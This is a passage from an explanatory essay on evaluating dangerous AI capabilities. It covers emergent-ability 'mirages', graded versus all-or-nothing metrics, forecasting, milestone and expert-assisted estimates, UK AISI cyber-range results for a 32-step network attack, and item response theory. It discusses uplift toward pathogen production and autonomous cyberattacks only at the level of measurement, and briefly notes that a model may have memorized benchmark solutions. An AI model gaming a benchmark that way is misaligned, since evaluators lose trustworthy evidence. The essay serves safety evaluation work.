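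Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, tested predictions based on the suspicion. They gave four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, problems in multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answers were four or five digits long, exact-match accuracy appeared to jump as model size increased. The researchers then counted how many tokens (the chunks of text that a model writes) they would have to change in the same outputs to correct each answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. When the researchers generated more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, so part of the apparent jump had come from using too few problems. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*^*L* predicts.

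Schaeffer and colleagues next surveyed BIG-Bench. By an automatic criterion, at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, jumps appeared under only 4 metrics, and 2 of these, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. The LaMDA models' jumps on this metric disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options. The 92% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use these two metrics, because if most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever their cause.

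Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. Autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, made steadily smaller errors as the networks grew. When they counted only images whose squared error was below a cutoff such as 0.003, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Another family of networks got gradually better at classifying handwritten characters, but seemed to jump when a result counted as correct only if the network got three out of three right.

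These experiments show that a metric can produce an apparent jump on its own, but not that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### From a mirage to a forecast

Some people have drawn a more reassuring conclusion, which requires a longer argument:

1. As models grow, their chance of getting each small part of a task right improves smoothly.
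2. An all-or-nothing metric turns that smooth improvement into a steep rise, in the way that *p*^*L* describes.
3. Reported jumps disappear when testers use graded metrics.
4. The graded metrics show what is really happening, so the jumps are artifacts.
5. Developers who watch graded metrics will therefore see dangerous abilities coming.

In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer drew this kind of conclusion about artificial general intelligence: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Whether that forecast is justified is crucial for a safety framework. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. Each premise also has its own problems.

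### Smooth averages can hide abrupt changes

The main evidence for smooth improvement comes from scaling laws, which describe how average error in predicting text falls as models grow. An average can fall smoothly while its components drop abruptly at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) split the overall error into groups of similar examples and found that some groups improved suddenly, which did not show in the total.

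Chance also plays a part in what a model learns. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add, using hundreds of random seeds, which determine a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They tested the models on numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one mostly failing and the other mostly succeeding. As size increased, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

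The split remained when the researchers measured each model's error continuously, by its loss on the worst token in the answer, so exact-match scoring did not cause it. They found a similar split in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, after resetting its last layers and retraining it with 80 different seeds on a mixture that was 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored near 0% on MMLU because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. When the model was three times as large, all the copies scored at about the level of guessing or better.

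A frontier developer usually can't afford to train the same model dozens of times, so each new model is only one sample of what its training could produce. Even if the probability of acquiring a skill rises smoothly from year to year, last year's model could lack the skill and this year's could have it, with no intermediate graded score as a warning. Zhao and colleagues used small or partly retrained models, so it is unclear how often this happens with frontier models.

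### Steps are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is false and use it as an approximation. The assumption matters a lot to anyone who wants to convert a graded score into a chance of complete success.

A model that passes 80% of the steps in a 20-step task on average can have very different rates of complete success. The rate is 0.80 if the model gets every step right in 80% of attempts and every step wrong in the rest, 0.01 if the steps are independent, and 0 if every attempt contains at least one failure. In general, for a task with *L* steps and an average step pass rate of *p*, the rate of complete success can be as high as *p* or as low as 1 − *L*(1 − *p*), or zero if that is negative. The range narrows only when *p* is close to 1. For 20 steps at *p* = 0.99, it runs from 0.80 to 0.99.

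Real models depart from independence in both directions. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which AI agents attempted the same tasks several times. In 83% of cases the attempts all succeeded or all failed, while independence would predict about 60%. Because successes are concentrated on certain tasks, the average rate of complete success across a mixed set of tasks rises earlier and more gradually than the simple formula implies.

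Longer tasks can also make each step harder. Ruiqi Zhao gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple calculations. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got them all right in 697 of 800 runs (87%). When the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain, it got those 24 right in only 573 runs (72%). That is lower than the 76% of runs that would have completed all 48 steps if the two halves were independent and each as hard as the 24-step chain. Further tests suggested that the main cause was the longer list of numbers in the prompt. A tester who measures steps one at a time, or in short exercises, could therefore overestimate how well a model will do on the full procedure.

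Errors can also cause further errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the models made, including larger models but not those trained to reason before answering. Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could carry out in one turn, from fewer than four for DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning to more than 100 for R1, the reasoning version. A developer who tested only V3 without reasoning would have missed this sharp increase in usefulness.

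Testers cannot tell which kind of dependence is present from the results of completed tasks alone. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human, which is the continuous equivalent of independent steps. He later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao proves that the curves on which he based this conclusion would also arise if the risk were constant within every task but some tasks were harder than others. To find out how the risk changes within a task, testers need to record whether the model is still on track at fixed points.

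### Some jumps remain under graded metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text before any later training. On 8 of 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were school and professional exams and math word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores climbed.

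The researchers then rescored the two exams with graded metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct answer stayed flat until about the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but only toward 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without learning anything about the right ones. This weakens the evidence from the LaMDA models, because Schaeffer and colleagues relied on the Brier score to make those jumps disappear.

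Du and colleagues found a long stretch without progress followed by a gradual climb, rather than a leap from nothing to mastery. A safety team would get no warning from a graded score during the flat stretch, but it may get some once the climb begins.

Jason Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives another example. At the model size where models learned to transliterate from the phonetic alphabet, their error on the correct answer, a graded measure, had a large kink. Other BIG-Bench metrics that gave partial credit rose sharply at the same size. Wei also finds that the jump in arithmetic is still visible when model size is plotted on a linear axis, so he rejects the suggestion that jumps are an illusion created by a logarithmic one.

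*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a way to test whether a particular jump reflects a real change in the model. Testers would score models of many sizes with both all-or-nothing and graded metrics, use the scores from before the jump to predict where the all-or-nothing score should rise sharply, and compare the prediction with the result. A break in the graded score itself would be evidence of a real change.

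The choice of metric can reverse a trend as well as change its steepness. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) scored the same numerical forecasts by language models in two ways. More capable models did better when scored only on predicting whether a quantity would pass a set threshold, with a rank correlation of +0.50 between capability and performance. They did worse when scored on the whole range of values they considered possible, because this score counted serious errors about extreme outcomes that the threshold score missed. Rescaling one score, as *p*^20 rescales *p*, could not reverse the ranking this way. The two scores measure different qualities, so a developer has to decide which one is relevant to the danger.

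### When only complete success matters

Wei's main reply to the mirage argument is that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and he thinks partial credit for 37 would be unhelpful and arbitrary. The arithmetic experiments support his point that partial credit can be arbitrary. If each digit is one token, 978 and 376 are equally close to 378 in tokens, although 978 is off by 600 and 376 by 2.

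Barak makes a related argument about reasoning, where one wrong step can spoil everything after it, so the steep curve reflects the task itself. Many dangerous procedures also fail if one step is wrong or missing. A person who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to produce a pathogen has not produced one, so the all-or-nothing score is the valid one for these procedures, and the graded score overstates what the person has achieved.

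However, an all-or-nothing test has to define success as the real threat does, and a malicious user can often try again. At *p* = 0.90, a single attempt at the 20-step task succeeds 12% of the time, but at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 73% of the time. A 50% chance of success requires a *p* of about 0.874 with ten attempts, compared with 0.966 with one. These figures assume that the user can recognize a failure and repeat the work. Extra attempts would help less if they tended to fail together.

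The user may also be able to do some of the steps alone. If a trained biologist can reliably do 15 of the 20 steps and needs the model for the other 5, then at *p* = 0.80 the chance of success is 0.8^5, or 33%, compared with 1% for a novice who needs the model for every step. The same model could therefore be dangerous when used by an expert but nearly useless to a novice, which is one reason developers write separate thresholds for the two groups.

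A randomized trial in a real laboratory shows that all-or-nothing and graded scores can differ widely. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. To succeed on the main outcome, which was all-or-nothing, a participant had to complete cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

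The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because participants who reached a late step in a task had already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries through to the end. A statistical model that used only the order of the steps, without assuming they were equally important, estimated the probability that AI helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

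So few people finished that the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' completion rates is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. The all-or-nothing result is therefore compatible with AI having more than doubled the chance of success or having cut it by three quarters. A developer could fairly say that the trial didn't show AI helping novices to complete the procedure, but not that AI made no difference. The graded results suggest that AI helped people get further, but they don't show whether people were close to overcoming the remaining obstacles.

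### Declaring a crossing and anticipating one

A metric for declaring a threshold crossed should match the danger the threshold describes. If the danger requires a finished product, that favors measuring complete success, given the number of attempts and the outside help a real user would have. A metric for anticipating the crossing should respond to improvements that come well before it, and those improvements should be detectable with a test of practical size. An all-or-nothing score can be excellent for declaring a crossing and poor for anticipating one.

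Suppose a model's error rate per step halves each year, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%. Its rate of complete success on the 20-step task then rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 60%, crossing the 50% cut in the fourth year. A developer who wants two years of lead time could set the alert threshold at 89% of steps, which the model would reach in the second year. A threshold of 10% complete success would be equivalent, since 0.89^20 is about 0.10, but the advantage of the graded score here is that it is more precise. In ten trials that year, the developer would have a 27% chance of seeing no complete successes, while scoring the 200 steps separately would give an estimate of 90% with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Experiments are needed to show whether graded scores give useful warning in practice, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) is one attempt to test such forecasts.

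The two cut scores that METR asks developers to publish, one for ruling a capability out and one for indicating that a model has it, therefore don't have to use the same metric. If they use different metrics, the developer needs evidence of how the two relate, because completing 89% of steps is equivalent to 10% complete success only if the steps are independent and about equally hard.

A model that always passes 19 steps and always fails the twentieth has a graded score of 95% and a complete-success rate of zero. It would set off the alert but might stay below the capability threshold for years, or cross it as soon as someone solved the remaining problem. The biology trial may have had a bottleneck like this. The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning, so participants who used them ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.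 An average across steps would hide this, so developers who use graded scores as an alert should also track the hardest steps separately.

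## Whether graded scores give earlier warning

An alert based on a graded score gives earlier warning only if the score predicts later complete success. Researchers can check this by hiding the results of the largest or newest models, forecasting them from the other models' results, and recording how far ahead the forecast reached and its error. Many of the best-known experiments date from 2024 or earlier and used models far weaker than those safety teams now test.

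### The probability of the correct answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so testers can record how likely the correct answer was even when the model wrote something else. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which this probability stops being predictable. They tested five families of open models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they correlated the models' scores with their training compute.

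The correlation weakened with each step from raw probability to test score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Multiple-choice scoring discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. After this step, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Accuracy, which depends only on which option has the highest probability, weakened the correlation further.

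A model can give the correct option a higher probability and still start getting the question wrong, because the probability of a wrong option can rise even more. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.10 and the three wrong ones 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 0.30 and the wrong ones 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02. The probability of the correct option has tripled, but its share among the options has fallen from 40% to 37.5%, and the larger model answers incorrectly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, with a spread of several orders of magnitude, and that the effects don't cancel out when testers average over many questions.

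This result counts against a remedy from the 2023 mirage paper, whose three authors also worked on this one. Switching to the Brier score had made some jumps disappear, but it did not restore the link between scores and compute, which shows that a metric can be smooth without being predictable.

The experiment measured correlations and did not include a forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on whether small models' scores predict those of larger models, and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Safety teams face a trade-off, because the score that correlates most closely with compute also measures what is furthest from anything a malicious user would do.

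### Looking for rare successes

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. One remedy is to keep sampling until the model has succeeded *r* times, instead of stopping after a fixed number of attempts. If that takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is about *r*/*K*. Ten successes in 20,000 attempts would give an estimate of 0.05%, with a relative error of about a third.

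Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* to measure small models' success rates, many of which ordinary tests would have recorded as zero. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, they used these rates to predict how well it would write code, and reported a deviation of only 0.05%. This is the most accurate of the early forecasts, but the model was tiny by current standards and a computer could check each short program.

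Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied a related idea to the number of queries a model receives. They estimated how likely each query in a small sample was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the highest of these probabilities to up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A developer could use this method to predict what a released model will do when millions of people use it, but not what next year's model will be able to do.

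Long tasks make repeated sampling expensive. One attempt at a simulated network attack described below cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, a tester would need about 300 attempts, or $25,500, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, the cost would be about $255,000. An attacker who could keep retrying after failures would pay the same, so a 1% success rate may already be a dangerous capability and not merely a sign of one. On a real network, though, failed attempts may alert the defenders.

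### Fine-tuned models and shared factors

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, measured how this shifted the point at which the ability appeared, and used the results to estimate where it would appear without fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of math word problems, they could in some cases correctly predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

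If a developer's training compute grew fourfold each year, that would amount to a year's notice. But this holds only "in some cases," and a developer who relies on the method must know beforehand which ones. For a weapons threshold, the developer would also have to deliberately train models on dangerous tasks or find a harmless substitute.

Another approach uses the fact that models good at one benchmark tend to be good at others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) reduced the benchmark scores of about 100 public models to a few common factors. Each factor rose smoothly with compute within a family of models. They then related the factors to performance on harder tasks, and used simpler tests and weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent (a model that acts through tools over many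 steps).

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made forecasts of this type for a specific date. They predicted general ability from release dates, then benchmark scores from general ability. They expected the best agents to solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, by the beginning of 2026. The best published scores at that time were about 81%.

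An error of six percentage points over about a year is respectable, but it arose because the forecast went above the highest score a model could fairly get. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that scores on this benchmark stayed flat for nearly a year while models kept improving at real programming. OpenAI then audited 138 of the problems and found faults in 59.4% of them, enough to put the highest fair score at about 83.6%. Mythos Preview then scored 93.9% in April 2026, ten months ahead of the trend line. The analysis suggests that the model may have memorized some solutions, although Anthropic says this was not the main explanation. A developer watching the benchmark would have seen scores stall and then jump for reasons that had little to do with programming ability.

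### Milestones and expert help

Most dangerous tasks don't have a single correct answer whose probability a tester can look up. For these, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of fallbacks in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Testers first let an agent attempt the whole task several times. If it never succeeds, they divide the task into milestones that must come in a fixed order. They start the agent at each milestone as though it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates.

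Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, so it completes the task 0.25% of the time. In 100 attempts at the whole task, there is a 78% chance of no successes, and only about five attempts pass the first milestone and go on to the second. If the tester instead makes 100 attempts at each half, which takes about the same effort, the variance of the estimated completion rate is 9.5 times lower.

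If the agent never passes some milestone, an expert helps. At every step, the agent produces several next actions, ranked by the probability the model gives them, and the expert picks the first one that would make progress. The lower the chosen action is in the ranking, the more bits of information the expert has supplied. Each bit halves the estimated probability of success. If even this fails, testers can calculate the probability that the model would write out a human's solution word for word, but this estimate ignores every other solution, so it can be too low by many orders of magnitude.

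Researchers later compared these estimates with actual success rates on ten purpose-built tasks, using GPT-4o for most of them and repeating every measurement 100 times. When they required the agent to pass every milestone in order, the milestone method worked well on nine of the ten tasks. It failed on the task with the lowest estimate, giving 0.1% when the true rate was 1%. Only seven attempts at that task had passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions that made the next part harder.

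When the researchers instead counted any correct final result as a success, as a real attacker would, seven of the ten true rates fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence intervals. The estimates were generally too low, which is the worse error for a safety test, because agents found routes that the milestones did not include. Milestones suit tasks that allow only one route, such as finding a Bitcoin wallet on a computer and emptying it.

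The expert method performed worse. It estimated a 5% success rate on a task where agents succeeded 30% of the time, and a rate that rounded to zero on one where they succeeded 20% of the time. This is partly because even the top-ranked action counts as one bit, so an agent that needed no help over ten steps would get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024. Adding trivial steps to an easy task can therefore give it the same score as a hard one, so no formula can convert the bits into a success rate. The researchers suggested having the expert count what share of the proposed actions would make progress. This gave estimates of 29.8% and 8.2% on the same two tasks, the second still less than half the true rate.

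### Successive models on a 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published both graded and all-or-nothing results for the same dangerous task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network) where models attempt a 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Models may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

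| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | About the same as Mythos Preview | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the lower result for GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the higher one and the second Mythos result.

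Counting completed steps gave earlier warning than counting complete attacks. No model before Mythos Preview had completed an attack, so *How good is Mythos?* could not fit a trend to those scores. But Opus 4.6 had already got halfway on average and completed 28 steps in its best attempt, and Mythos Preview's average was only slightly above the trend in earlier models' averages, although few of those were comparable. An alert set at 16 steps would have gone off about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, 16 is easy to choose in hindsight, and two months may be too short to build safeguards.

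The difference between zero and three complete attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks. If both models had been equally likely to succeed, there would have been an 11% chance that all three successes in the 20 attempts came from Mythos Preview. More attempts with Opus 4.6 might have produced a success in February.

The averages also allow a rough forecast of complete attacks. If the steps come strictly in order, each is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure, an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step and 22% for the whole attack. An average of 22 implies 97.6% and 46%. Opus 4.6 should therefore have completed the attack in about two of ten attempts. It completed none, an outcome with a 9% chance under these assumptions. Mythos Preview should have completed four or five, but completed three. Both results are lower than the forecast, as they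 would be if the last steps were harder than the rest, but ten attempts are too few to be sure.

The averages also depend on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so some of its failures may have been unfinished attacks. Testers can anticipate what later models might do by giving today's model a larger budget than usual. If it succeeds, a later model may succeed with fewer tokens.

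AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so its score of zero was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version, which was the same model at a later stage of training, completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that tests only at each release could miss such an improvement.

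### When partial credit misleads

A model that averages 16 out of 32 steps may have more or less than half of the difficulty left. The open model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. A forecast from its first seven steps would have ranked it at the top. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the curves cannot show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. The cause affects the lead time, because somebody could supply a missing technique in an afternoon, while fixing a general weakness at long tasks may require a new model.

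Partial credit can also reward knowledge that adds no danger. For example, a 20-point marking scheme for a weapons-related task might give 12 points for textbook biology and 8 for rare practical knowledge. If the alert is set at 10 points, a model that knows all the textbook biology but none of the rare material scores 12 and triggers it, while a model with 2 textbook points and 7 of the rare ones scores 9 and does not. Testers could reduce this problem by subtracting the score people achieve with an ordinary internet search, or by setting a separate alert for the rare items.

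Dividing a task into steps can itself help the model. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises from 2024, breaks each exercise into questions, such as which file contains a certain weakness. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that the best model with this guidance completed 46.8% of the subtasks, while a different model, the best without it, solved 17.5% of the exercises. Agents had trouble connecting the pieces, and the questions showed them some of the connections, so the subtask score partly measured how well a model follows directions.

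Graded scores give no warning if testers have no task of suitable difficulty. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, express this in a theoretical model. They place tests along a single scale of danger, *y*, and let *r*(*y*) stand for how sensitive the tests are at each level. If the threshold is at *y*\* and a model has reached a higher level *y*ₜ, the probability that testing has revealed the crossing is

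1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral taken from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

If sensitivity is a constant *k*, models advance an average of 1/*k* past the threshold before anyone notices, so doubling the sensitivity halves the delay. If no test covers the range just above the threshold, *r* is zero there and the crossing goes unnoticed until models advance beyond that range. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting investment between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. The formula also gives a detection probability of zero at the moment of crossing, so a developer who wants warning before the crossing also needs sensitive tests below the threshold.

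AISI's next hard range, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has stronger defenses than The Last Ones, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12, and mentions a misconfiguration in the test. AISI's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A forecaster would have needed to know whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed at the first obstacle or the last, which the completion counts alone cannot show.

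Even a smooth series with many data points can mislead people who extrapolate it. AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks, in human working time, that models complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. The revision would have moved the expected arrival of a danger three doublings away from 24 months to 14. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. The February estimate had looked stable because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But that check only tests how much the fitted rate depends on each model already included, so it can't show whether later models will follow the trend. The two new models also succeeded on nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, and AISI could no longer tell from this suite how far ahead of the trend they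 were.

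## Item response models of AI ability

Item response models explain why AISI's cyber tasks could no longer show how capable Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were, and what sort of tasks would have helped. Psychometricians developed item response models for human exams. They treat each pass or failure as depending on both the test taker's ability and the item's difficulty, and they estimate the two separately. Adding 100 easy questions to a test raises everyone's pass rate but should barely change the estimated abilities.

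### The response curve

The simplest version is the Rasch model, or one-parameter model. Every test taker has an ability θ and every item has a difficulty *b*, both on the same scale, and the chance of a pass depends only on the gap between them:

*P* = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*).

The link function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The chance is 73% if ability is 1 unit above difficulty, 88% at 2 units above and 98% at 4 units above. The gap θ − *b* is the natural logarithm of the odds of passing, *P*/(1 − *P*), so psychometricians call the unit a logit. Each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

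In the Rasch model, all items separate strong test takers from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each item a discrimination *a*:

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

A test taker 1 unit above an item's difficulty now passes 62% of the time if the item's discrimination, *a*, is 0.5 and 88% if *a* is 2. AI tests often need this extra parameter. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks. A parallel study, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), rejected the one-parameter model for the same reason.

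On multiple-choice items, even a test taker with no relevant ability sometimes passes. A guessing parameter *c* raises the bottom of the curve to allow for this:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, set the guessing parameter *c* at 0.25 for four-option questions on biology and chemistry. A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty then answers it correctly 62.5% of the time, which is the 25% from guessing plus half of the remaining 75%.

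Item response models can also use graded scores. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fits one to the probabilities that AI models assign to answers, as well as to the models' passes and failures.

### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

Testers start with only a table of passes and failures, with a row for each AI model and a column for each item. They look for the values of θ, *a* and *b* that make this table most probable. A common method is to estimate *a* and *b* first, averaging over the abilities the AI models might have, and then to hold those values fixed while estimating each AI model's ability.

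The table cannot determine where the scale's zero is, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and so the predicted probabilities, unchanged. It cannot determine the unit either, because multiplying every θ and *b* by 10 and dividing every *a* by 10 also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Whoever fits the model has to set both by convention, for example by giving the test takers an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

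Stevens permitted these changes, to the zero point and the unit, on an interval scale, so a rule based on a ratio of abilities is arbitrary. A rule based on the gap between two abilities is also arbitrary unless the scale has equal intervals, which depends on the choice of the logistic curve.

Estimates are unstable when there are few test takers. If every AI model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite, even if the split happened by chance. Likewise, if every model passes an item, its best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity. Such results are rare in human exams, which often have thousands of test takers, but AI studies have far fewer.

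Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dealt with this by adding priors, which are starting assumptions that pull extreme estimates back toward ordinary values. To check whether the priors helped, they split the AI models into two halves, fitted each half separately and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept 76% of their discrimination in the other half when the fit used priors, but only 38% when it didn't.

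### Test information and saturated tests

The same equations show how precisely a test can locate a test taker. Suppose the item parameters are known, and let *x* be 1 for each item passed and 0 for each item failed. The logarithm of the probability of the observed results is

ℓ(θ) = Σ [*x* log *P* + (1 − *x*) log(1 − *P*)],

with the sum taken over the items. Without guessing, the slope of the response curve is *aP*(1 − *P*), so differentiating ℓ gives

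ℓ′(θ) = Σ *a*(*x* − *P*).

The best estimate of θ is where this equals zero. Differentiating again and changing the sign gives the test information:

*I*(θ) = Σ *a*²*P*(1 − *P*).

Test information, *I*(θ), measures how sharply the log-likelihood ℓ curves at its peak. If the peak is sharp, abilities slightly above or below the estimate fit the results noticeably worse. The standard error of the estimate is approximately 1/√*I*(θ).

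For each item, *P*(1 − *P*) is largest when *P* is one half and shrinks toward zero as *P* approaches 0 or 1. An item is therefore most informative about test takers with an even chance of passing it. The table shows three tests of 100 items, all with *a* = 1, taken by a model with θ = 2.

| Difficulty of all 100 items | Chance of passing each item | Test information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
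| *b* = −2 | 98% | 1.8 | 0.75 |
| *b* = 0 | 88% | 10.5 | 0.31 |
| *b* = 2 | 50% | 25 | 0.20 |

The easiest test is saturated for this model. A stronger model, with θ = 3, would pass 99 items on average instead of 98, a difference that chance can easily hide. On the hardest test, it would pass 73 on average instead of 50. It would take about 1,400 easy items to measure this model's ability as precisely as 100 hard ones. This model also has a 16% chance of passing all 100 easy items, in which case its best-fitting ability is infinite and the results only set a lower bound.

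A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed a low threshold. Passing 98 of the easy items is overwhelming evidence that a model's ability is above −2. The test is much less useful for a threshold at θ = 2. Suppose a model's estimated ability is 1.6. If all abilities were equally plausible beforehand, the chance that its true ability is above 2 would be about 26% if the estimate came from the easy test and 2.5% if it came from the hard one. A developer could reasonably conclude from the hard test, but not from the easy one, that the model had not crossed the threshold.

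Item difficulties should therefore cluster near the cut score. But *a benchmark is a sensor* explains that items of similar difficulty are sensitive only to a narrow range of capability, while varying their difficulty widely covers a wider range with more noise. Spreading the 100 items evenly from *b* = −4 to *b* = 4 gives a standard error of about 0.30 at both θ = −2 and θ = 2. A developer with an alert threshold at 0 and a capability threshold at 2 could put 50 items at each and get a standard error of 0.24 at both.

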